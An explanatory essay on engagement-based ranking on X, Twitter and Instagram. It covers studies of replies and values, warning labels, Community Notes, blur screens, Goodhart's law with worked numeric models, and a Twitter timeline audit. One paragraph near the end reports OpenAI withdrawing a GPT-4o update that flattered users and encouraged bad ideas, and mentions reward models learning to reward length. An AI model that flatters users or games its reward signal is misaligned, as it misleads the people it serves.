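The researchers recruited 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) calls the selection random, but quotas only fix the make-up of the group, and people who agree to have their feeds recorded may differ from those who refuse. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. Participants also filled in a questionnaire based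 on Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts on the same values and compared the scores with each participant's answers.

Posts from accounts that people followed on X tended to reflect what those people said they valued. But overall, a person's stated values correlated negatively with the values in the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify for them.

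Epstein and colleagues trace this to replies, which made up only 6.8% of the interactions. Most interactions were likes and reposts. Epstein told 404 Media that it was in replies that he saw meaningful misalignment between people's values and the posts they responded to. Stanford HAI goes further in its summary, claiming that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That seems too broad if the misalignment was in such a small share of the interactions.

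The pattern was stronger for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues write that Democrats saw many posts that clashed with their values and replied to them, and that the algorithm learned preferentially from those replies. Epstein said the difference might arise because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. The first explanation doesn't require the algorithm to treat anyone's replies differently.

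### What the X study can't show

The study is observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. People can only reply to what they see, so someone whose feed is already full of disagreeable posts will probably write more objections. Replies and disagreeable posts would then be correlated even if X's ranking didn't use replies at all.

If amplification means the difference between the For You and Following feeds, it can also correlate negatively with people's values when For You has learned nothing about them. Suppose Ann cares a lot about tolerance and Ben doesn't. Tolerance appears in 30% of the posts from accounts Ann follows and 10% of the posts from accounts Ben follows. If For You shows them both the same posts, 20% of which express tolerance, Ann gets less of it than in her Following feed and Ben gets more. Many such pairs would produce a negative correlation. How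 much of the published correlation could arise this way depends on how the calculation treats the posts that For You could have shown. The example wouldn't explain a tendency for X to learn more from replies than from likes, but Epstein says only that there seems to be "some evidence" of that.

A randomised experiment avoids both problems. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found that switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. This result shows an effect of the algorithm as a whole. Isolating the effect of replies would require varying the reply weight at random, which only X can do.

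Posts that express values someone doesn't share are not necessarily "ragebait", the word that much of the coverage used. They may not make that person angry, and people may want to see some of what they disagree with. Replies don't show which posts people want to see, so *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter, also considered which posts users say they want to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when participants set up feeds according to values they chose, the order of posts didn't correlate with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds. On that evidence, X's ordering seems unrelated to people's values, whereas Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm worked against them. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the first concerns the order of posts in a feed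 and the second concerns which posts the algorithm amplifies.

The data are also two years old. They were collected after X published its 2023 weights but before it published the August 2026 ones, so neither set necessarily describes the feeds that participants saw.

### X's answer

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study on 18 August 2026. He wrote that its finding was "no longer true", but agreed with much of its diagnosis. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it.

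Bier's statement is the strongest available evidence for the causal claim. X can run experiments that outsiders can't, and Bier had little to gain by admitting that the company had known. But he made the statement in a short post without data, while announcing that the problem was mostly solved.

According to Bier, X reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" in July. The published code doesn't seem to match the 15x figure. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the reply weight for mutual follows, raising it from 5 to 20. That is a fourfold increase, whereas a 15x boost would raise the weight to 75. Bier may have been describing the bonus loosely, or X may have used a different setting in July.

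It may seem odd to fight angry replies by rewarding replies more. The change works, if it does, by moving friends' posts past the strangers' posts that people argue with. The table takes two posts with invented reply probabilities and includes X's usual 25% cut for strangers:

| Post | Predicted chance of a reply | Reply term before | Reply term after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday news | 2% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
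| Stranger's provocation | 8% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The provocative post keeps its score but falls below the holiday news, which the bonus has raised. Someone with many active friends on X could see far fewer provocations near the top of the feed, but someone who follows only news accounts and celebrities, few of whom follow back, would see hardly any difference. The bonus also raises a friend's post that starts a fight. Unlike Facebook's cut to the weight of the angry reaction, it doesn't reduce the credit a post gets from angry responses.

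Nobody outside X appears to have confirmed the tenfold reduction. Bier did not define ragebait or give before-and-after figures. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that its writer's own feed "suggests otherwise", but this is one person's impression. Researchers could collect feeds again with a browser extension and see whether the mismatch has shrunk since 2024, but much else about X has also changed in that time. Attributing a reduction to the new weight would require X to publish a comparison with users it had randomly kept on the old one.

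## When warning labels and fact-checks add attention

Platforms also attach warnings, labels and corrections to posts, where every reader can see them. Like reports and blocks, these are *protective signals*, which people or platforms use to limit the harm an item does. A warning can backfire because readers may look more closely at the post or share it to object to it. The ranking system may then show the post to more people because of that response.

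The studies below measured either what readers do or the total engagement after both readers and the ranking system have responded, but none observed the ranking step. The results depend on the type of warning. Blocking people from sharing a post stopped it spreading on Twitter. Blurred screens over upsetting images put off only a minority of viewers. Fact-checks that X displayed within about two days of a post sharply reduced further reposts. The best evidence of a warning adding attention comes from fact-checks that appeared later, when posts gained views and replies.

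Labelling a post changes what readers see, while demoting it lowers its ranking score, and a platform can do either without the other. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) reviews systems at TikTok, Meta, X and YouTube in which users write corrective notes on other people's posts. All four companies stress that they don't lower a post's rank because it has a note. If that's true, a note can reduce a post's reach only by changing how people respond to the post.

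### Twitter's labels in 2020

*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson et al., 2021) cites Twitter's announcement that it had labelled roughly 300,000 tweets about the 2020 US election. Twitter also stopped people from retweeting, replying to or liking 456 tweets.

Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, examined 115 users, most of them verified, who had each posted at least three labelled tweets. For each user, Zannettou calculated the average engagement with labelled and unlabelled tweets. The table gives the median user's averages.

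| Engagement per tweet | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 10,304 | 3,834 |
| Retweets | 3,533 | 1,129 |
| Quote tweets | 351 | 123 |
| Replies | 494 | 236 |

Labelled tweets got two to three times as much engagement as unlabelled ones, but the labels may not have caused the difference. Zannettou didn't know when Twitter had added each label or how much engagement the tweet already had by then, and thinks Twitter probably prioritised labelling tweets that were already popular.

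This selection problem can make a label that works look harmful. Suppose a label cuts a tweet's retweets by a fifth, and Twitter labels tweets that would otherwise have got 10,000 retweets but not tweets that would have got 3,000. The labelled tweets still end up with 8,000 retweets each, more than two and a half times as many as the others. Comparing each user's labelled tweets with their unlabelled ones, as Zannettou did, removes differences in audience size between users, but not differences between one person's tweets. A politician's claim of a stolen election will probably get more retweets than the same politician's birthday greeting, even without a label.

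Sanderson and colleagues tracked how Donald Trump's tweets from 1 November 2020 to 8 January 2021 spread over time. The study covered 1,149 tweets, according to *Despite warning labels, Trump's election misinformation tweets spread widely* (2021), an announcement from CSMaP, their research centre at New York University. Labelled and unlabelled tweets gained retweets at similar rates for the first two hours, but the labelled tweets kept spreading for longer. The label may have drawn attention to them, or claims about a stolen election may stay interesting for longer than other tweets. Sanderson and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

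The effect of the blocks is easier to judge. Twitter imposed them within an hour of publication on average, and the growth in retweets then flattened abruptly. Until then, these tweets had been spreading faster than either of the other groups, so the flattening can't be explained by Twitter having chosen dull tweets to block. But the blocks did little to limit the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where people posted them more often than messages that Twitter had only labelled or had left alone. People may have been protesting against the blocks, or these claims may have been the most popular ones anyway.

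These findings rest on few blocked tweets. In an earlier count of 36,218 tweets from 3,482 accounts, CSMaP found 160 labelled tweets, 68 of them Trump's, and 44 blocked tweets, 16 of them Trump's.

### Taking the content of the tweet into account

In *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman (2022) tried to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the claim it was attached to, using more than 1,200 of Trump's tweets and nearly 2.4 million replies. Nieman Lab's *Perfect moderation does not exist* (2022) reports the raw figures, in which labelled tweets got about 36% more likes, 70% more retweets and 88% more quote tweets. But the statistical analysis found that how readily people shared or engaged with a tweet depended on whether it was false, and that labelling made no overall difference.

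The wording of the label seemed to matter. People interacted less with a tweet if the label shared its words or topic, and tweets with stronger rebuttals tended to get less toxic replies. Nieman Lab gives "This claim about election fraud is disputed" as an example of a weak rebuttal, and that label accounted for 58% of the labelled tweets in Zannettou's data. Papakyriakopoulos also told Nieman Lab that engagement went up when Twitter incorrectly applied a true-or-false label to a tweet. The incorrect labels may have added attention, but this is a correlation from one very unusual account.

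Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who sees a warning. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024), an experiment with 2,049 people, found that warnings from a platform, from fact-checkers and from AI all reduced people's trust in false information and their stated intention to share it. Warnings from other users reduced trust but did not reduce the intention to share by a statistically significant amount. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (Blanchar and Norris, 2024) examined "disputed" tags on Trump's election claims and questioned how well such tags work against misinformation that is already widespread. Neither experiment measured the spread of real posts, and people don't always share what they say they would.

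Zannettou read a sample of quote tweets, in which someone reposts a tweet with a comment. Many debunked the labelled claim or mocked its author, and others repeated the claim approvingly. Accounts that Zannettou's software classed as Republican had posted 73% of the labelled tweets, whereas accounts classed as Democratic had posted 57% of the tweets quoting them. So opponents probably wrote a good share of the quote tweets. As with angry replies, a formula that counts quotes raises the original post's score even when the quotes object to it.

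### Community Notes and matched posts

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, lets volunteers propose a correction to a post. X displays it only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Most proposed notes never appear. This is a weakness of the system, but it gives researchers a natural comparison group in the posts whose notes weren't displayed, since somebody thought those were misleading too.

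A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead in the opposite direction from Zannettou's, overstating how much notes reduce engagement. Posts on X lose attention quickly as they age, so engagement would fall after a note even if nobody read the note. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, accounted for this by estimating how engagement with each post would have changed without its note.

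The researchers followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 and recorded their engagement every five minutes. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average's views, replies, likes and reposts matched the noted post's as closely as possible until the note appeared. The gap afterwards is the estimated effect of the note. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour.

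| Measure, 48 hours after the note | Change in growth since the note | Change in total since posting |
|---|---|---|
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |

The totals changed much less because most of the engagement came before the note.

Two other methods give broadly similar results. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among posts that received notes with the change among similar posts over the same period. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the notes. According to Slaughter and colleagues, the paper estimated that notes reduced reposts by between 45.6% and 55.2% in each month from March to June 2023.

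X ran the most direct test itself, comparing users who could see notes with a control group who couldn't. It reported that notes cut people's decisions to like and repost misinformation by 25% to 34%. Selection isn't a problem because both groups could encounter the same posts. But the test can't measure the whole effect on spread, because when someone who can see notes decides not to repost, their followers in the control group miss the post as well.

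The matched comparison also has weaknesses. A post whose note won broad agreement may be more plainly false than one whose note didn't, and might have faded sooner anyway. Slaughter and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and their conclusions held. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a displayed note can lose its helpful status after new ratings, and then it disappears. Readers may therefore have been unable to see the note during some of the hours counted as "after the note", which would make notes look less effective than they are.

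These results don't show that Community Notes has reduced misinformation on X as a whole. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect on retweets or likes when X expanded the programme, and suggests that notes came too late to catch posts at their most viral. This is compatible with the other results, because halving a post's remaining spread achieves little if most of the spread has already happened. Coverage has also worsened by one measure, as *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful, and so displayed, has broadly declined since May 2024.

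Notes don't seem to reduce authors' later misleading posts either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared authors whose posts got a displayed note with authors whose notes stayed hidden, using posts from October 2022 to June 2024, and detected no reduction among the corrected authors.

### Late notes and angry replies

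Slaughter and colleagues also divided the noted posts into four groups by how long the note took to appear:

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

In the slowest group, views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies grew 27.0% more, while likes still fell by 22.2%. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that notes may draw attention to stale posts. Notifications are one possible reason, since *Beyond Community Notes* lists X among the platforms that alert everyone who replied to, liked or reposted a post when it gets a note. The researchers also found small increases on many posts that had few reposts before the note.

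These increases are percentages of the remaining engagement, which is usually small for a two-day-old post. The researchers also describe the breakdown as exploratory. Posts that get late notes may differ from other posts in ways that change how people respond.

Notes also change the tone of the replies. In *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024) analysed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that received notes, to see whether anger and moral outrage jumped when each note appeared. Anger rose by 13.2% and moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust, by 16.0%. The increases were larger for political posts. Manual checks suggest that people were mostly angry at the post or its author, not at the note.

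Total anger can fall even when replies get angrier. If Slaughter's 21.9% fall in replies applied to the same posts, total anger would fall by about 12% (0.781 × 1.132 = 0.884). With a late note that brought 27% more replies, total anger would rise by about 44%.

### Screens that people click through

Instagram covers some graphic images with a blur and a warning, which viewers can remove. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi found that most people choose to look. One study asked Instagram users what they would do if they came across one of these images, and another showed them a covered image and let them uncover it or move on. In both, 80% to 85% chose to see it. People with more severe symptoms of depression or similar problems were no more likely to avoid the image, although the screens are supposed to help vulnerable people do so.

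Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, showed people a series of screened images among ordinary ones. Many kept uncovering them, which suggests that the novelty of a single screened image doesn't alone explain why people look. In *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 people spent up to five minutes on a mock Instagram feed. On average they uncovered 70.7% of the screened images, and about half uncovered every one. These figures exclude another 34 people who thought the task required them to look.

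The pattern was similar outside the laboratory. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a seven-day diary of the warnings they saw. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still viewed the content, citing curiosity. Bridgland, who led the study, compares the warnings to forbidden fruit.

The click-through rates alone don't support that comparison. Without a screen, everyone who scrolled to an image would have seen it, so a screen that people remove 71% of the time still prevents 29% of the exposures. To show that a warning attracts people, researchers need to compare it with a cover without one. Bridgland's thesis, *Is forewarned forearmed?*, makes this kind of comparison and reports that people seemed eager to view distressing material when it came with a trigger warning instead of a neutral message. So the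 warning text may arouse curiosity even while the blur reduces how many people see the image.

A warning screen also makes people tap to see an image they might otherwise have only glanced at. If a platform treated the tap as a sign of interest, it would show more upsetting images to people who had only been curious about one. *A nervous wait* raises this possibility, noting that algorithms select content based on previous engagement, but the study's mock feed didn't adapt to what people did. It is not known how Instagram's ranking system treats such taps.

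### From readers' responses to a post's score

The Community Notes studies get closer to the ranking step because they use real posts on X, but they still measure only totals. Slaughter and colleagues counted views from algorithmic and chronological feeds together. Views fell by 13.5% after a note, even though X says it doesn't demote noted posts. Fewer reposts would lower views without any change in ranking, since fewer followers would see the post. Fewer likes and replies could also lower the scores the ranking model predicts. The view counts can't separate the effect of fewer reposts from the effect of lower scores.

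The following table gives the number of actions per 1,000 views in the 48 hours after a note, calculated from Slaughter's averages. The last row applies X's August 2026 weights to show how a scoring formula could count these responses.

| Action per 1,000 views | Weight | Without a note | With a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.5 | 4.09 | 2.65 |
| Reposts | 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Replies | 5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
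| **Weighted sum** | | **5.57** | **4.37** |

If the model's predictions followed these averages, a note would lower this part of the score by about 22%. Likes per view fall by 35%, but replies per view fall by only 10%, and the formula gives replies more weight than likes. With the 2023 reply weight of 13.5, this part would fall by about 16%. The calculation leaves out the formula's other terms.

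For notes that took more than 47 hours, replies per view rose by about 12%, while likes per view fell by about 32% and reposts per view by about 17%. If these posts otherwise had the same mix of actions as noted posts in general, the extra replies would outweigh the lost likes and reposts at a reply weight above about 10. X's standard reply weight was above that in 2023 and is below it now, so a late note might have raised a post's score slightly then but would lower it today. A late note could still raise the score of an original post by a mutual follow, because the reply weight for those posts is 20.

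## Why a proxy metric departs from its goal

Facebook's angry face and X's replies were misleading metrics for different reasons, but there is also a general reason to expect proxy metrics to fail. When a platform optimises heavily for a proxy metric, the metric tends to become a worse measure of the goal, even if the two were closely related beforehand. Platforms still need proxies because, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, a high-level goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't help them decide which post to show to whom.

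This tendency is called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Strathern's sentence does not explain why the measure stops working. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

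In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy depends on other factors besides the goal, so choosing the highest score partly selects for those factors. A post published just as a big football match ends may collect likes because millions of people pick up their phones then, and its like count overstates how good it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems with AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.

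*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A post with 20 comments has probably interested its readers more than a post with two, but the BuzzFeed post that Jonah Peretti complained about had 16,000 comments, many of them hostile. A test on ordinary posts wouldn't reveal this problem, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal form harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

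In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. People may well comment more on posts they found worth their time. But if designers make the comment box bigger, comments will rise across the feed without the posts getting any better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone who wants the reward that the proxy brings. For example, publishers who know that comments raise reach can write "comment YES if you love your mum". Facebook demotes this sort of engagement bait, and *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* tested its use in posts that help people give up smoking. The baiting posts reached significantly fewer of the page's fans than the control posts. Facebook's defence also relies on an imperfect proxy, because health campaigns can use the same phrases that it treats as a sign of manipulation.

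### Picking the top post from a noisy measure

The regressional form is the easiest to put into numbers. Let V be a post's value to the viewer. The ranking system measures only the post's engagement, U, which equals V plus independent noise. Suppose V and the noise are normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 3. U then has a variance of 4, a quarter of which comes from V. On average, a quarter of any post's lead in engagement reflects value and the rest is noise.

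The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation of U is 2, so the post with the most engagement has a U of about 6.48. Its expected value to the viewer is a quarter of that, or 1.62. The most valuable post has a value of about 3.24, so ranking by engagement gives the viewer, on average, half the value of the best post.

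The half comes from the correlation between U and V, which is 0.5. When U and V are normally distributed and V is measured in its own standard deviations, the expected value of the top post is always 3.24 times that correlation.

A post picked at random has an expected value of zero, so even a rather poor proxy helps a lot here. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat, because one can "just use Bayes" and discount each score for its noise. Discounting gives a realistic estimate for the top post, 1.62 instead of 6.48, but if every post is equally noisy, it shrinks all the scores alike and leaves their order unchanged. It changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others, as they would be for new posts that few people have seen.

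Bell-shaped noise also does fairly little harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same sum with noise of several shapes. With bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring items falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. The harm is greater when the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, as when a dull post gets a million views because a celebrity shared it by accident. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the goal has an upper limit, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then lowers it, until the chosen items are no better than random ones.

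El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this case to derive a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it is safe to pick the top 49% of items, but not a smaller share. Picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. X shows a viewer 35 posts out of a few thousand, which is about 1%, and the correlation between engagement and value is surely nowhere near that high. But the rule applies only to heavy-tailed noise, and they didn't measure the noise in any real feed.

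El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how far people's tastes shift towards what they are shown. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the highest measure scored 986 for satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that it isn't compelling evidence about real systems. But it does show that choosing the version with the highest measure can give a very poor result, even when the measure correlates well with satisfaction across all versions.

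### When provocation pushes out value

Noise in engagement that is unrelated to a post's value can waste a platform's effort, but it can't make the top-ranked post worse, on average, than a random one. However large the noise, a more valuable post is at least as likely to rank first as a less valuable one. Engagement ranking can do worse than random selection only if the other factors that drive engagement are linked to low value.

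Replace the noise with provocation, B, which covers everything about a post that makes people react apart from its value. Now U = V + B, and provocative posts tend to be less valuable. The covariance between engagement and value, which decides whether they rise together, is:

Cov(U, V) = Var(V) + Cov(B, V)

This is negative whenever the covariance of B and V is below minus the variance of V. Say that V has a standard deviation of 1, B has one of 2.5, and their correlation is −0.5. Then:

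- Cov(B, V) = −0.5 × 1 × 2.5 = −1.25, so Cov(U, V) = 1 − 1.25 = −0.25.
- Var(U) = 1 + 6.25 − 2.5 = 4.75, so U has a standard deviation of about 2.18.
- The correlation between U and V is −0.25 ÷ 2.18, or about −0.115.
- The expected value of the top post among 1,000 is 3.24 × −0.115, or about −0.4.

The viewer would be better off with a post picked at random. The next table shows the results of both calculations for smaller and larger pools of candidates.

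| Posts to choose from | Value of the best post | Value of the top post by engagement: unrelated noise | Value of the top post by engagement: provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | −0.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | −0.44 |

A larger pool of posts helps the viewer if engagement is distorted only by unrelated noise. If provocation raises engagement, a larger pool makes the results worse for the viewer, and so would more accurate prediction of engagement, because both help the system find the most provocative posts. Engineers who judged their work by engagement would see either change as an improvement.

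The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the correlation between provocation and value were −0.4, the top post would be worth as much as a random one, and at −0.3 it would be worth about 0.34 more. If provocation varied no more than value does, no correlation could make harder selection harmful. Harder selection therefore does harm only if provocative posts tend to be worse and provocation varies enough between posts to outweigh the differences in value. The amount of variation needs to be measured, not assumed.

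### Impulsive choices and considered ones

Engagement might contain something like B partly because people often act on impulse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes only by what guests eat will refill it either way. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading them.

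The model splits each user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive, and "system 2" thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants. Someone scrolling through a feed meets one item after another:

1. With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1, and the person moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".
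2. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more.
3. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.

A session therefore has a stretch that the person wants, lasting 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and then a stretch of pure impulse, lasting *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Adding them up gives:

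expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 can foresee all this, so the person doesn't open the app if the net benefit of a visit would be negative. The table shows what happens as content gets more moreish, with *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 held fixed.

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed per session | Net benefit to the user |
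|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement as sessions grew from 10 items to 15, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and prove that, in this case, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

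Longer sessions can also result from better content, so session length alone doesn't show whether users are better off. If the platform had instead improved its content so that system 2 wanted 14 items on average, with no moreishness, sessions would again last 14 items, but the net benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable as well. To model this, suppose that *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 when *p* is 0 towards 2.5 as *p* approaches 1. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when sessions last about 12 items. If the platform keeps raising *p* until sessions are as long as possible, they last about 24 items and the benefit falls to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to the peak, and the platform can't tell from session lengths when it has passed that point.

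This model is theoretical, and it assumes that the considered self is always right about what is good for the person. Someone who enjoyed an unplanned evening of videos might disagree. The model also has only one type of user. If users had different breaking points, a platform would lose them gradually and might notice in time. Retention gives the platform information that session length doesn't, because system 2 decides whether to visit. But in the first three rows of the table, the user loses four-fifths of the benefit without missing a visit.

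Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but recognised that they often engaged with posts from low-quality sources they didn't endorse. The researchers deliberately left out people without this gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

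### Asking people about their own timelines

If much of people's engagement is impulsive, they should rate the posts an engagement-based feed selects no higher than other posts. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 and published the results in 2025 in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to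 see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
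|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader feels better about own side | +0.08 |
| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
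| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Anger stood out even more among political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations for authors and 0.37 for readers. Readers felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three, because platforms test for whatever brings users back.

Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranked timeline, yet these participants barely preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less. These results resemble the two calculations above. Across all tweets, engagement looks like a weak proxy that still does slightly better than recency. Within politics, selecting for engagement seems to have lowered the value of what people saw. The political difference is small, though. If ratings followed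 bell curves, a random political tweet from the chronological timeline would be rated higher than one from the ranked timeline only about 55% of the time.

The audit has several weaknesses. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and all had agreed to install an extension. Rating some 20 tweets is also very different from scrolling past them. When the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets for emotion, partisanship and hostility, the results were qualitatively the same, so participants' biases probably don't explain those findings. The researchers could not use this method to check whether people wanted the tweets. Still, the results are consistent with Epstein and colleagues' later finding that replies on X matched people's stated values less well than likes and reposts did.

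Milli and colleagues then tested an alternative timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and built the timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. It had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than Twitter's ranking.

The new timeline contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the opponents. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reinforce echo chambers. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new timeline made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

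The pool of candidate tweets may partly explain this. The new timeline could only draw on about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained any. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of at random, the timeline contained far less hostile content and no more content from the reader's own side. This part of the study was exploratory. Nobody used the new timeline, so the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

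Even explicit ratings can mislead a system that optimises them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, but people also give one when an answer tells them they are right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes another way such training can go wrong. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that predicts people's ratings may learn to reward length,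 and the chatbot then writes longer answers that are no better.

### Evidence from inside the platforms

Platforms can compare engagement with quality across far more posts than outside researchers can. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. It defines quality as a score that an item gets regardless of who sees it, for example for being informative or not being spam. Many participants had found that quality was negatively correlated with predicted engagement. The negative correlation did not appear everywhere, but many described it as large and an important problem. It was especially strong for shares, and some found it stronger for political and health content.

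Most of the platforms' data remain private, but Facebook's leaked documents and public statements support the claim:

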